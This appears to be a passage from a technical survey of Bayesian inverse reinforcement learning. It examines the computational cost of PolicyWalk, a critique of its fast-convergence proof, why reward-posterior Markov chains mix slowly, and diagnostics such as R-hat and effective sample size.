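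The third move of the two-state example shows both updates. At rewards (1, 1), the stored policy "move in state 0, stay in state 1" has an M with rows (1, 1) and (0, 2), and both values are 2. Raising R0 by 0.5 adds 0.5 × (1, 0) to the values, giving 2.5 and 2. Switching state 0 to "stay" changes the rows of M to (2, 0) and (0, 2) and the values to 3 and 2. Switching state 1 to "move" then raises its value to 2.5. Policy iteration found these same values earlier, when it made both switches in a single round.

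The table gives approximate multiplication counts for four actions. The dense solve uses Gaussian elimination, which takes about N^3/3 multiplications. The rank-one column includes both the row d M and the final product.

| States | New values, same policy (N) | All Q-values, full table (4N^2) | All Q-values, stored products (4N) | Rank-one update (2N^2) | Dense solve, per round (N^3/3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
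| 16 | 16 | 1,024 | 64 | 512 | 1,365 |
| 144 | 144 | 82,944 | 576 | 41,472 | 995,328 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 4 million | 4,000 | 2 million | 333 million |

If the old policy is still optimal and the program checks it with the full table, a proposal takes about 4 million multiplications at 1,000 states. A single round of solving the equations again takes about 337 million, or 84 times as many. The ratio is 13 at 144 states and 2.3 at 16. With the stored products, a proposal at 1,000 states takes about 5,000 multiplications, but each accepted change of policy then also requires updating those products, which takes on the order of kN^2 multiplications.

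These savings depend on the implementation. Line 4 of the algorithm requires the Q-values of pi under R', and a program that follows it literally may solve the linear equations for every proposal. Such a program does the computation listed in the last column of the table each time and saves only the additional rounds of policy iteration.

Ramachandran and Amir say that PolicyWalk needs no more memory than GridWalk, up to a constant factor. This remains true when M is stored as long as the transition table is full, because M has N^2 entries and the table has kN^2. In a gridworld the table is much smaller. With 1,000 cells, four actions and at most five successors per action, it has at most 20,000 nonzero entries, while M can have a million.

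*A Tutorial Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends computing values by repeated backups rather than through the inverse matrix. This is reasonable for a single evaluation, but a sampler can use one inverse for many proposals. Rounding errors build up over a long series of rank-one updates, so the program should recompute M from time to time. Recomputing it after every N updates adds on the order of N^2 operations per update, the same order as the update itself.

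### How often does the policy change, and by how much?

Ramachandran and Amir write that the new optimal policy is "usually only slightly different from the old one". They don't report how often PolicyWalk had to repair its policy or how many actions each repair changed.

In the two-state example with delta = 0.5 and rewards between -2 and 2, there are 81 grid points with four possible proposals each, including those that leave the box. Of these 324 proposals, 16 require a repair, all from points where the two rewards are equal, so the long-run repair rate is 4.9%. The demonstration doesn't change this rate, because points with equal rewards have a likelihood of 0.5, which is also the average over the grid. The rate is 2.8% for delta = 0.25 and 8% for delta = 1. Repairs are rare here, but each one replaces the whole policy, because the choice in both states depends on which reward is higher.

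Larger problems with irregular transitions should behave more as Ramachandran and Amir expect. As the reward changes in these problems, two actions usually become equally good in one state at a time, so a small enough step changes the best action in only one state. Gridworlds are more regular, and lowering the reward of a cell on a popular route can change the best direction in many cells that lead to it.

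Choi and Kim provide the nearest thing to a measurement, though their method searches for the maximum of the posterior instead of sampling from it. For each policy it finds, their program stores a matrix of linear inequalities that describes all the rewards for which that policy is optimal. If a new reward vector satisfies one of these sets, the program reuses the stored policy and gradient. They report that this made the search 1.5 to 4.2 times as fast. If reuse took no time and all other steps took equal time, these speedups would mean that the program reused a stored result in 33% to 76% of its steps. Reuse does take some time, so the true shares were probably higher.

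This is only indirect evidence about PolicyWalk. Choi and Kim's program can reuse any earlier policy, while PolicyWalk stores only the latest. A search that converges on one peak is also more likely to stay among the same few policies than a chain that explores the whole posterior. But each gradient step changes all the reward weights at once, so the old policy is less likely to remain optimal than after a change to one reward.

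Bajgar and colleagues use the same idea in ValueWalk, where a determinant needs recalculating only when the optimal policy changes, but they don't report how often it changed. This frequency can't be inferred from their timings of complete samplers, because seconds per effective sample also depend on mixing. Anyone running PolicyWalk could measure how often its policy changes by adding two counters to line 6, one for repairs and one for the actions each repair changes.

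### When the old policy helps less

A policy is guaranteed to remain optimal after a grid move if, in every state, the Q-value of its action exceeds that of each alternative by at least gamma × delta/(1 - gamma). This follows from the column update, because the entries of a column of M lie between 0 and 1/(1 - gamma). For gamma = 0.95, the required margin is 19 delta. Many policies remain optimal with smaller margins, but the bound grows with delta and gamma, which is why long steps and a discount factor close to 1 make repairs more likely.

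Near-ties between actions also matter more as the problem grows. With 1,000 states and four actions, the stored policy's actions have to be compared with 3,000 alternatives, and the policy needs repair if even one alternative is better. The demonstrations favour rewards that give the expert's actions a clear advantage, but only in the states they cover. In other states, changes to the reward can much more easily change which action is best.

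Later samplers often change every reward in one proposal. If the old policy is still optimal, the program must then compute V = M R' in full, which takes N^2 multiplications instead of N. *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses proposals that replace the whole vector of feature weights, where each state's reward is a weighted sum of features. Storing the value of each feature under the current policy reduces the work. With 576 states and 36 weights, as in one of Choi and Kim's gridworlds, computing the new values takes 20,736 multiplications instead of 331,776.

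But changing many rewards at once makes the policy more likely to change in several places. A proposal that moves 1,000 rewards by delta each can end at the same point as 1,000 separate grid moves, where the old policy may be wrong in many states. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* runs PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which makes long moves of this kind. *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* proposes a sampler for its own model that draws each candidate reward afresh from the prior, so the previous policy is little better than an arbitrary starting point.

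Some models of the expert rule out this shortcut. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, assume an expert whose future choices are random too, which replaces the maximum in the Bellman equation with a smooth function. The expert's policy then generally changes whenever the rewards change the relative values of its actions, so no stored policy stays exactly right across a region of rewards. Their problems also have a fixed number of time steps, and the program computes the values by working backwards through all of them, regardless of the chain's previous reward function. Shah and colleagues describe their sampling algorithm as "relatively noisy and slow" and search for the single most likely reward instead.

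### What happens if planning stops early?

A program can also save time by stopping value iteration before it converges. Each backup multiplies the largest error by at most gamma, so with gamma = 0.95, at most 0.6% of the initial error remains after 100 backups. If Rmax = 2 and the values start at zero, the initial error is at most 40, and 100 backups reduce it to at most 0.24.

That error can still be too large for the likelihood. If every Q-value is within e of its true value, the log-likelihood of K demonstrations is within 2 × alpha × K × e of its true value. With ten demonstrations, alpha = 1 and e = 0.24, the log-likelihood can be off by 4.7, which changes the likelihood by a factor of about 114. Guaranteeing an error below 0.01 in the log-likelihood would take about 220 backups.

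This worst case is usually too pessimistic, because an error that raises or lowers all the Q-values equally cancels in the Boltzmann likelihood. Rawat and Rust make a similar point about policies, which do not change when all values shift by a constant. In the two-state example at R = (0,1), two backups starting from zero give Q-values of 0.5 for moving out of state 0 and 0 for staying. The true values are 1 and 0.5, but the difference is the same, so the likelihood is already correct. After only one backup, both actions have the same value and the likelihood is 0.5 for every reward vector. The chain would then sample from the prior and give state 1 a 50% chance of being the better state, instead of 65%.

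Running the chain longer does not correct this. If the program always starts from zero and applies the same number of backups, it assigns each reward vector a fixed but inaccurate density. The Metropolis-Hastings rule balances moves between points in proportion to that density, so the chain converges to the wrong distribution. Stopping after n backups assumes an expert who plans over only n steps, including the current one. Rewards the expert could not reach in those n steps have no effect on the likelihood. This assumption would suit the short-sighted expert in the 2007 experiments, but not one who plans further ahead.

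Starting each truncated calculation from the previous values makes the error smaller but harder to analyse. With 100 backups per proposal and delta = 0.5, the error bound settles at about 0.06 instead of 0.24. However, the computed density at a reward vector depends on the path the chain took to reach it and can differ between visits, so the usual proof that the chain samples from a particular distribution no longer applies.

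A small error in the values can produce the wrong policy. *The Value Iteration Algorithm is Not Strongly Polynomial for Discounted Dynamic Programming* (2013) constructs problems in which value iteration needs arbitrarily many backups to find the optimal policy. Choosing the wrong policy has little effect on the likelihood when the competing actions have nearly equal values, because the Boltzmann formula depends on those values and not on which one ranks first. PolicyWalk as published avoids truncation error by running policy iteration until no change of action improves the policy, which leaves only rounding error in the Q-values.

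## What does the proof of fast convergence establish?

Storing the policy reduces the computation in each step of PolicyWalk but not the number of steps. Ramachandran and Amir prove a bound on the number of steps for a uniform prior over the cube of reward vectors with entries between -Rmax and Rmax, where Rmax is of order 1/N. Under these conditions, PolicyWalk samples from the posterior to within an error epsilon in order N^2 log(1/epsilon) steps, where "order" leaves out any factor that does not depend on N or epsilon.

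According to the theorem, the walk needs to visit only a tiny fraction of the 10^N points in a grid with ten points per side. Two steps of the proof are loose, but both can be repaired. The size of the omitted factor is a more serious problem.

### The lemma behind the theorem

A chain mixes slowly if it has a bottleneck, meaning two large regions that it rarely moves between. Vempala explains the standard measure of bottlenecks, the conductance phi. When a chain in equilibrium is in a given set of points, it has some probability of leaving that set at the next step. The conductance is the smallest such probability over all sets that hold at most half of the total probability. Crossing the worst bottleneck takes about 1/phi steps on average, and the mixing time is at most about 2/phi^2.

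Log-concave densities, such as Gaussians, have no bad bottlenecks. A density F is log-concave if, for any two points x and y, its logarithm f never falls below the straight line joining f(x) and f(y) anywhere between them. Such a density has a single peak or plateau, so a walk never has to cross a valley between peaks.

Applegate and Kannan (1991), in *Sampling and Integration of Near Log-Concave functions*, studied a grid walk on functions that come close to this condition. In the form that Ramachandran and Amir quote, their lemma concerns a positive function F on the N-dimensional cube with entries between -d and d. It needs two constants, here called L and b, such that for all points x and y and every w between 0 and 1

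|f(x) - f(y)| ≤ L × (largest difference between matching coordinates of x and y),

f(w x + (1 - w) y) ≥ w f(x) + (1 - w) f(y) - b.

GridWalk then comes within epsilon of F in order

N^2 d^2 L^2 e^(2b) log(1/epsilon)

steps. The Lipschitz constant L limits how steeply the log density can rise or fall. The constant b measures the distance from log-concavity and limits the depth of the valleys. Between two equally high peaks, the density can fall by a factor of at most e^b. With b = 0.1 the valley is at most 10% lower than the peaks, but with b = 20 the density can fall by a factor of 485 million.

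Frieze and Kannan (1999), in *Log-Sobolev Inequalities and Sampling from Log-Concave Distributions*, analyse the same walk for b = 0, and their result helps to explain the rest of the formula. Apart from logarithmic terms, their bound is proportional to N D^2 / delta^2, where D is the body's diameter and delta is the grid spacing. The cube's diameter is 2d times the square root of N, so the bound is proportional to N^2 d^2 / delta^2. The density must also change little within one grid cell, which a spacing of order 1/L ensures. Substituting 1/L for delta gives N^2 d^2 L^2. Delta does not appear in the 2007 theorem, but a much finer grid would need more steps, because a random walk needs about four times as many steps to cover the same distance when each step is half as long.

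The quoted lemma also has no term for the starting point. A bound for the same walk in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization* (2014) contains the factor log(1/p), where p is the probability of the least likely grid point. This factor grows at least in proportion to N. In the sharper analysis by Frieze and Kannan, the number of steps includes only the logarithm of this factor, so the missing term matters little.

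### From optimal values to a nearly linear function

Ramachandran and Amir apply the lemma to the likelihood without its normaliser, so that

f(R) = alpha × [sum over the K demonstrations of Q*(s,a)].

For a fixed policy, each Q-value is a linear function of R. Q* is the maximum of these linear functions over all policies, so it is convex, and a sum of convex functions is also convex. The lemma requires f to be nearly concave, so the proof has to show that f does not curve upwards very much.

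It does this by comparing f with a linear function. Pick any policy pi and let f_pi be the same sum with the Q-values of pi in place of Q*. Since pi may be worse than the optimal policy, f_pi is never above f. All Q-values lie between -Rmax/(1 - gamma) and Rmax/(1 - gamma), so f is at most alpha K Rmax/(1 - gamma) and f_pi is at least the negative of that number. The two functions therefore differ by at most

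b = 2 alpha K Rmax / (1 - gamma).

At a point between R and R', f is at least f_pi, and f_pi there equals the weighted average of f_pi(R) and f_pi(R'). That average is at most b below the weighted average of f(R) and f(R'), as the lemma requires.

The published proof has N where this formula has K, so it assumes that the number of observations equals the number of states. If Rmax is of order 1/N, the two N's cancel and b is a constant. Since d = Rmax and L is of order N in the proof, N^2 d^2 L^2 is then of order N^2, and e^(2b) is a constant factor.

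In this problem, the factor e^(2b) comes from a bound on the conductance. The weight exp(f) is between exp(f_pi) and e^b times exp(f_pi), and exp(f_pi) is log-concave. Replacing exp(f_pi) with exp(f) can't reduce the unnormalised flow out of any set, but it can increase the set's weight by a factor of up to e^b. The conductance therefore falls by a factor of at most e^b, and the bound on the mixing time contains the inverse square of the conductance.

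### Repairing the two loose steps

To find L, the 2007 proof divides the largest difference in f across the whole cube by a distance of order 1/N. That is not enough, because the Lipschitz condition must also hold for reward vectors that are very close together. A direct argument gives the same order of magnitude. If no reward changes by more than h, the value of every policy changes by at most h/(1 - gamma), and so does every Q*. The sum f then changes by at most alpha K h/(1 - gamma), so

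L = alpha K / (1 - gamma).

For K = N this is of order N, as the proof claims.

The other gap is the missing normaliser, which changes the samples considerably and should stay in the likelihood. With it, each demonstration contributes

alpha Q*(s,a) - log [sum over a' of exp(alpha Q*(s,a'))].

The logarithm of a sum of exponentials is convex and increases with each argument. Every Q* is convex in R, so the logarithm is also convex in R, and subtracting it adds a concave function to f. A concave function satisfies the lemma's second condition with b = 0, so the condition still holds with the same b.

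Only L needs a new estimate. The normalised likelihood depends on differences between Q-values in the same state, and such a difference changes by at most 2 gamma h/(1 - gamma) when no reward changes by more than h. The new L is therefore at most 2 alpha gamma K/(1 - gamma), which is less than twice the old one, and the bound on the number of steps grows less than fourfold. The theorem therefore still holds for the Boltzmann likelihood with Q*. *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) instead uses the Q-values of the demonstrator's own random policy. The argument does not cover that version, because those values are not convex in R in general.

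The same reasoning extends the theorem to Gaussian and Laplacian priors restricted to the cube. Their log densities are concave, so they leave b unchanged, but they increase L. The reasoning does not extend to the Beta prior that Ramachandran and Amir suggest for planning problems, where a few states have high rewards and most have low ones. That prior's density is highest at both ends of the reward range and lower in the middle, so its log density is not concave.

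### How large is the hidden factor?

With the direct value of L, the product d L equals b/2. The bound for the 2007 likelihood is then N^2 b^2 e^(2b) log(1/epsilon), up to a constant. Apart from N and epsilon, the features of the problem affect this bound only through b.

If alpha = 1, gamma = 0.9, K = N and Rmax = 1/N, then b is 20 for every N, and e^(2b) is e^40, or about 240 quadrillion. For 1,000 states, N^2 is only a million, so nearly all of the bound's size comes from e^(2b), which the theorem treats as a constant.

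Shrinking the rewards also makes the modelled expert less decisive. The log-odds between two actions in the same state are alpha times the difference between their Q-values, so they are at most 2 alpha gamma Rmax/(1 - gamma). The table shows these limits for four cases. The last column is for a state with two actions.

| States N | Rmax | b | e^(2b) | Largest log-odds | Highest chance of choosing the better action |
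|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1/16 | 20 | 2.4 × 10^17 | 1.125 | 75% |
| 1,000 | 1/1,000 | 20 | 2.4 × 10^17 | 0.018 | 50.4% |
| 16 | 1 | 320 | about 10^278 | 18 | almost 100% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 20,000 | about 10^17,372 | 18 | almost 100% |

At 1,000 states, an expert who satisfies the theorem's condition with Rmax = 1/N acts almost at random. With Rmax = 1, the expert can have clear preferences, but the guarantee is then astronomically large even for 16 states. The 16-state experiment of 2007 was probably closer to this case, since its plots show rewards between -1 and 1. (Ramachandran and Amir do not report alpha, gamma or the number of observations, so the actual b is unknown.)

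Other choices of alpha and gamma do not remove the conflict, because the hidden factor can be small only when the demonstrations provide very little information about the reward. Each demonstration can change the log-likelihood by at most 4 alpha gamma Rmax/(1 - gamma) across the cube, so for all K demonstrations the highest likelihood is at most e^(2 gamma b) times the lowest. If b = 0.1 and gamma = 0.9, that ratio is at most 1.2, and the posterior is almost the same as the uniform prior.

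In that situation, a Markov chain is hardly necessary. Rejection sampling could draw reward vectors from the prior and keep each with a probability proportional to its likelihood. It needs on average at most e^(2 gamma b) draws per accepted sample, which is about six for b = 1 and gamma = 0.9, regardless of N. The accepted samples are independent and come from the exact posterior. Each draw requires planning from scratch, but under the same conditions the theorem's bound on the number of PolicyWalk steps grows with N^2.

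Part of the hidden factor comes from a crude estimate of b, because the proof compares f with one arbitrary policy throughout the cube. For a point between R and R', a better choice is the policy that is optimal for the nearer of the two. This reduces b to alpha gamma^2 K Rmax/(1 - gamma). In the first two rows of the table, b falls from 20 to 8.1 and e^(2b) falls to about 11 million. In the third row, b is still about 130 and e^(2b) is more than 10^112.

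### Does rescaling the rewards remove the restriction?

Ramachandran and Amir write that the condition on Rmax is "not really a restriction" because a user can compute the mean reward in the small cube and then multiply it by a constant, which scales all values and leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Scaling any one reward vector does preserve its optimal policy, but this does not make the small cube's posterior a scaled copy of the large cube's.

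If alpha stays fixed while the cube shrinks by a factor of c, every difference between Q-values shrinks by the same factor, so the demonstrations have less influence on the posterior. Multiplying the samples by c then gives samples from the posterior for an expert with rationality coefficient alpha/c. For 1,000 states, reducing Rmax from 1 to 1/1,000 and rescaling the samples is equivalent to lowering alpha from 1 to 0.001.

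The effect is visible even with two states. With alpha = 2, one observed move from state 0 to state 1, and rewards between -1 and 1, the probability that state 1 is better is about 65%. If the sampler uses Rmax = 1/N = 0.5 instead, the probability is about 58%, and doubling the rewards afterwards does not change it. In larger problems the two posterior means can point in different directions, so they are not guaranteed to lead to the same policy.

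Raising alpha by the same factor c would preserve the original posterior, but it would also restore the original b, which depends on the product alpha Rmax. In the two-state example, b is 8 both for alpha = 2 and Rmax = 1 and for alpha = 4 and Rmax = 0.5. L doubles while d halves, so the rest of the bound does not change either. Rescaling can therefore strengthen the guarantee only by changing the posterior.

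### Why the theorem does not show slow mixing either

The theorem gives an upper bound on the number of steps, and a chain may need far fewer. The two-state example is an extreme case. With gamma = 0.5, alpha = 2, rewards between -2 and 2 and one demonstration (K = 1), the formula b = 2 alpha K Rmax/(1 - gamma) gives b = 16. The hidden factor e^(2b) is then about 79 trillion, for a walk on a grid of 81 points. But the normalised log-likelihood, -log(1 + exp(-(R1 - R0))), is concave, so the true b is zero and the factor is 1.

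Larger problems may not be so well behaved. Ramachandran and Amir describe the posterior as typically multimodal, and a density with several separate peaks isn't log-concave, so Frieze and Kannan's bound for exactly log-concave densities does not apply to it. PolicyWalk's speed then depends on the depth and width of the valleys between the peaks, which b limits only in the worst case. Proving that a chain is slow would require finding a set of reward vectors with low conductance, and the 2007 paper does not attempt this.

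No later theorem appears to extend the fast-convergence result to informative demonstrations, although the literature on random walks is large and may contain an applicable result. Bajgar and colleagues replaced random jumps with a gradient-based sampler because of the practical trade-off between long and short steps, which does not depend on any mixing bound.

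## Why do reward chains mix slowly, and how is convergence checked?

The theoretical bound on PolicyWalk's mixing time is too loose to predict how long a chain will take to mix on a given problem. Small worked examples show which features of a reward posterior slow a random walk and by how much.

### Flat directions

In the two-state example, the likelihood depends only on the difference R1 - R0. With alpha = 2 and gamma = 0.5 as before, suppose the expert leaves state 0 in 73 of 100 observed choices. The likelihood then peaks where R1 - R0 is about 1, with a standard deviation of about 0.23. The observations don't constrain the average of the two rewards. If each reward has a Gaussian prior with a standard deviation of 10, their average has a standard deviation of 7.1. The posterior is therefore a long, narrow diagonal ridge in the plane of R0 and R1.

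PolicyWalk can't step along this ridge, because it changes one reward at a time. To raise both rewards, it has to step off the top of the ridge and back again. With delta = 0.25, each accepted step raises or lowers the average by 0.125, and both directions are equally likely. A random walk needs about (7.1/0.125)^2, or 3,200, such steps to travel one standard deviation (7.1). The chain accepts about 56% of its proposals here, so this takes about 5,700 proposals.

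Longer steps don't help, because with delta = 1 a step from the top of the ridge lands where the likelihood is thousands of times lower, and the chain accepts only about one such proposal in 8,000. More data also slows the chain. Four times as many observations make the ridge half as wide, so the steps must be half as long and the chain needs four times as many steps.

One remedy is to occasionally propose adding the same constant to every reward. This leaves the likelihood unchanged, so only the prior limits the size of the move. Another remedy is to fix one reward at zero, which removes the flat direction but also changes the prior.

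When each state-action pair has its own reward, potential shaping creates more flat directions. Raising Phi(s) by c lowers the reward of every action in s by c and raises the reward of every action that can lead to s by gamma c times the probability of arriving there. All the Q-values in s fall by c, so the differences between them stay the same and so does the likelihood. In a gridworld with deterministic moves, an inner cell has four actions and four moves that lead into it, so eight rewards have to change together to keep the likelihood fixed. There is one such direction per state, which matches the N undetermined numbers that Cao and colleagues counted. If rewards depend only on the state, most of these directions disappear, because shaping would have to change the reward by the same amount for every action in a state, but adding the same constant to every reward still leaves the likelihood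 unchanged.

Bajgar and colleagues found such ridges in their nine-state gridworld, where the sampled rewards of some pairs of states were very strongly correlated.

### States with little information

Demonstrations usually cover only part of the environment. If a state's reward has almost no effect on the choices the expert was seen to make, its posterior is nearly the same as its prior, and the chain has to cross the whole prior to sample it properly. PolicyWalk picks any one reward in only one step out of N, and that reward then needs about (sigma/delta)^2 changes to travel one prior standard deviation sigma. The total is

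N (sigma/delta)^2 steps,

which is 14,400 for N = 144, sigma = 10 and delta = 1. One effective draw costs about four times as much, or 57,600 steps, because the correlation between draws dies away gradually.

The same formula applies to the nine-state gridworld, where Bajgar and colleagues used sigma = 10 and collected a million samples with the original PolicyWalk. If delta was 1, the chain would produce one effective draw per 3,600 steps for a reward that the demonstrations give no information about, or about 280 in the whole run.

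Demonstrations can provide information about a state's reward even if the expert never visits that state. In the same gridworld, the expert always avoids an obstacle cell, and the posterior puts nearly all its probability on that cell having a lower reward than the two cells below it. The sampler can infer this because it is given the transition probabilities, which show that the expert could have entered the cell.

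### Separate explanations

Suppose an expert gives up a guaranteed reward of 3 to open a door, and can then take the better of two prizes, x and y. If alpha is very large and discounting is negligible, max(x,y) must be at least 3. Either prize could be the large one, so with a standard normal prior on each, the posterior has two equal peaks, at (3,0) and (0,3).

A chain at (3,0) can't lower x until y has reached 3, so it has to pass through the corner where both prizes are worth at least 3. The density in that corner is highest at (3,3), where it is about 1.1% (e^-4.5) of the density at (3,0). The corner holds about 1/1,500 of the posterior probability. If the certain reward were 5 instead of 3, the corner would hold about one seven-millionth. With a smaller alpha, values slightly below the threshold remain possible, and the density falls less between the peaks.

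A chain that never crosses can lead to a bad decision. The true posterior mean of each prize is 1.64, but a chain stuck near (3,0) gives about 3.28 for x and 0 for y. An apprentice choosing between prize x alone and a certain reward of 2 should take the certain reward, but with the stuck chain's estimate it would choose x.

Ramachandran and Amir call reward posteriors multimodal but do not measure how deep the valleys between the peaks are. Rival explanations of an expert's behavior do not always form separate peaks. In the nine-state gridworld, the expert heads for a corner cell that ends the episode. That cell may have a positive reward, or the other cells may have negative rewards that the expert wants to escape. Bajgar and colleagues found that the corner's reward ranged from positive to mildly negative, and was negative only in samples where other rewards were negative too. Their grid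 walk and their own sampler, which moves through values instead of rewards, gave matching distributions for all nine rewards, so neither seems to have become stuck in one explanation. The example of the prizes behind the door is different because the expert's choice depends on the larger prize, so the sampler can lower one prize only after raising the other.

### Step size

PolicyWalk uses the same spacing, delta, for every reward. The ridge in the two-state example requires steps of about 0.25, while steps of 10 or more could work for a reward with no data and a prior standard deviation of 10. With a delta of 0.25, crossing the prior in the 144-state example takes 230,400 steps instead of 14,400.

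A sampler that changes all the rewards at once has the same trade-off. The table is for 144 rewards with independent standard normal posteriors and a proposal that adds independent Gaussian noise to each.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Share of proposals accepted | Proposals needed to move each reward about one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 90% | 2,800 |
| 0.2 | 23% | 110 |
| 0.5 | 0.3% | 1,300 |

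The slowest chain has the highest acceptance rate, so a high rate is not evidence of good mixing. A very low rate is also a bad sign. Roy (2019), in *Convergence diagnostics for Markov chain Monte Carlo*, fitted a logistic regression with a standard program whose default settings gave an acceptance rate of 11%. The chains stayed at the same values for long stretches and barely overlapped. Retuning them to a rate of about 40% helped, but 30,000 steps of each chain were still equivalent to fewer than 1,000 independent draws.

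Some reward samplers tune the step size while they run. *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* computes a correction

(step size) / sqrt(i + 1) × (current acceptance rate - target rate)

at iteration i. Adding this correction to the step size is sensible, because a chain that accepts too often should take longer steps, and the square root makes the changes shrink over time. The accompanying text describes the reverse, a smaller step when the acceptance rate is too high, which would raise the rate further. This may be only a slip in the description, but anyone who reimplements the method should use the formula with a plus sign. Gradient-based samplers ease the trade-off by choosing long moves that follow the shape of the posterior.

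### Trace plots and R-hat

The simplest check is a trace plot, which shows the value of one reward at each step of the chain. Flat stretches mean the chain is rejecting many proposals in a row, and a slow drift means its steps are too short or it hasn't yet settled. Roy repeats the usual advice that a good trace should look like "a hairy caterpillar".

Such plots are hard to inspect for every reward. *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (2019) shows traces for three randomly chosen weights out of 65, from a run of 100,000 steps, and describes them as mixing rapidly. If five of the 65 weights had mixed badly, three random picks would have had a 78% chance of missing all five.

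R-hat, which Gelman and Rubin introduced in 1992, reduces the comparison to one number per reward. The user runs several chains from widely dispersed starting points and discards the burn-in. For n draws per chain, let W be the average variance within a chain and V the variance of the chain means. Then

R-hat = square root of [(n - 1)/n + V/W].

If all the chains have explored the same distribution, their means agree, V is close to zero and R-hat is close to 1. If the chains are in different regions, V is large and R-hat rises above 1. In the prize example, two chains near (3,0) and two near (0,3) give an R-hat of about 2.8 for x.

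For a long time, most users accepted R-hat values below 1.1. Roy shows that this threshold can lead users to stop a chain too early, even when the target has a single peak. In a simple example with a true mean of 1, R-hat for four chains fell below 1.1 within 100 steps, when the standard error of the estimated mean was still 0.11. Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (2019), in *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization*, recommend at least four chains and a threshold of 1.01. They also split each chain in half and treat the halves as separate chains, because two chains that drift in the same way can have similar overall means.

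The original R-hat compares only the means of the chains. In one test, Vehtari and colleagues gave one of four chains a third of the variance of the others, and the original R-hat stayed well below 1.1. A reward chain could have too little variance in the same way if it explored only the middle of the prior for a state with little information about its reward. Their improved R-hat uses the ranks of the draws and also compares how far the draws spread around the centre, so it detects this problem.

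### Effective sample size and thinning

Chains can agree with one another and still give imprecise estimates, so Vehtari and colleagues also recommend an effective sample size above 400. With 400 independent draws, the standard error of a posterior mean is 5% of the posterior standard deviation. By this standard, the million steps in the nine-state example would be too few for an uninformed reward if delta were 1.

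Published chain lengths vary widely, partly because some steps take much more computation than others. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (2020) uses 200,000 steps, discards the first 5,000 and keeps every 20th of the rest, which leaves 9,750 draws. This many steps is practical because its likelihood compares the total rewards of trajectories and needs no planning. Bajgar and colleagues used a gradient-based sampler in the nine-state gridworld and collected 1,000 draws after 100 warm-up steps, with an R-hat of at most 1.01 for every reward. For LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing, they collected 10,000 draws. The main text gives the warm-up as 4,000 steps, but the appendix gives it as 2,000.

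*Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses much shorter runs. After each new demonstration, it restarts the sampler, takes 100 warm-up steps and 200 draws, and generally keeps 50 of those draws. Even if the 50 are independent, the standard error of a posterior mean is 14% of the posterior standard deviation, and an event with 5% probability appears in only two or three draws. Fifty draws may be enough to choose the next question for an expert, but they are too few to estimate rare risks.

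Keeping only every 20th or every fourth draw is called thinning. Roy generally advises against it because it discards information, except when storage is limited or when using a draw takes more computation than producing it. The second exception can apply in active learning, where a program may have to do further planning for each sampled reward.

### When every chain is in the same mode

All these checks use only the reward functions the chains have visited. The table shows the checks' results for the two prizes when four long chains never cross between the peaks.

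| Check | Two chains near each peak | All four chains near (3,0) |
|---|---|---|
| Trace plot of x | Two separate bands | One steady band |
| R-hat for x | About 2.8 | About 1 |
| Effective sample size from all chains together | About 2 | Large |
| Estimated mean of x (true value 1.64) | 1.64 | 3.28 |

The effective sample size is about 2 because, as Vehtari and colleagues observed, an estimate that combines the chains is close to the number of modes they have found when the modes are well separated. An estimate from a single chain can be far too high. The correct mean in the second column is partly luck, because three chains near one peak and one near the other would give a mean of 2.46 or 0.82.

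If each of the four chains is equally likely to end up near either peak, all four end up near the same peak in one run out of eight. With eight chains, this happens in one run out of 128. If a peak attracts only 5% of the starting points, all four chains miss it 81% of the time.

Roy shows that chains can pass the usual convergence checks after missing most of a distribution. He started four chains in the same mode of a six-mode distribution and ran each for 30,000 steps. The trace plots looked acceptable, R-hat fell below 1.1 within 3,000 steps, and the chains passed two further tests that compare different parts of a single chain. The effective sample sizes were between 412 and 469 per chain, above the threshold of 400. Another check, which compares the draws with the target density, estimated that the chain had missed 88% of the distribution, but it requires numerical integration and is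 impractical for more than a few rewards. *Revisiting the Gelman-Rubin Diagnostic* (2018) reports the same problem with five chains that all started in the same mode of a two-mode distribution. Both the original R-hat and the paper's improved version indicated convergence before any chain had reached the other mode.

The R-hat test therefore requires dispersed starting points. Drawing them from the reward prior is a reasonable default. Starting from the solution of another inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, as *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* did, can shorten the burn-in. But if every chain starts from the same solution, a good R-hat is weak evidence of convergence.

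A high R-hat does not show why the chains disagree. Gu, Lakatos and Hamis (2026), in *The MCMC convergence graph*, compute R-hat for each pair of chains and link the pairs with a value below 1.05. Two or more linked groups indicate separate modes, while many unlinked chains indicate poor mixing. In a test with two equally probable modes, the ordinary R-hat was 5.7, and the graph correctly divided eight chains into groups of five and three. The share of chains in a mode therefore does not estimate its posterior weight, and pooling the draws can give the wrong mean. The graph needs at least two chains per mode and can't show a mode that no chain has visited.

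### Grouping demonstrations by expert

The July 2026 study by Katupilla and Lakshminath gives an example of a reward chain that appears to get stuck. The demonstrations come from several experts, and the sampler must infer which experts belong together and what each group wants. The Dirichlet process prior does not fix the number of groups. Each sweep reassigns every trajectory to an existing or new group, then makes a Metropolis-Hastings proposal for each group's reward weights. The environment is ObjectWorld, a 10-by-10 grid in which rewards depend on the colours of nearby objects. Two simulated experts provide ten trajectories each; one prefers red objects and the other prefers blue.

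Katupilla and Lakshminath score the grouping with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a random one. After 300 sweeps, their tuning runs had three groups and an index of 0.458. The main run used the same settings but ran for 500 sweeps, and it ended with the correct two groups and an index of 1. They conclude that the chain needs more than 300 sweeps to escape an intermediate grouping.

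Their other results make this explanation less certain. The main run found two groups by about sweep 250, and a separate run scored 0.800 after only 100 sweeps. The differences may be due as much to chance as to chain length, and running several chains with different random seeds would have shown which. The main run's burn-in of 100 sweeps was also too short, since the chain took about 150 more to reach the right number of groups.

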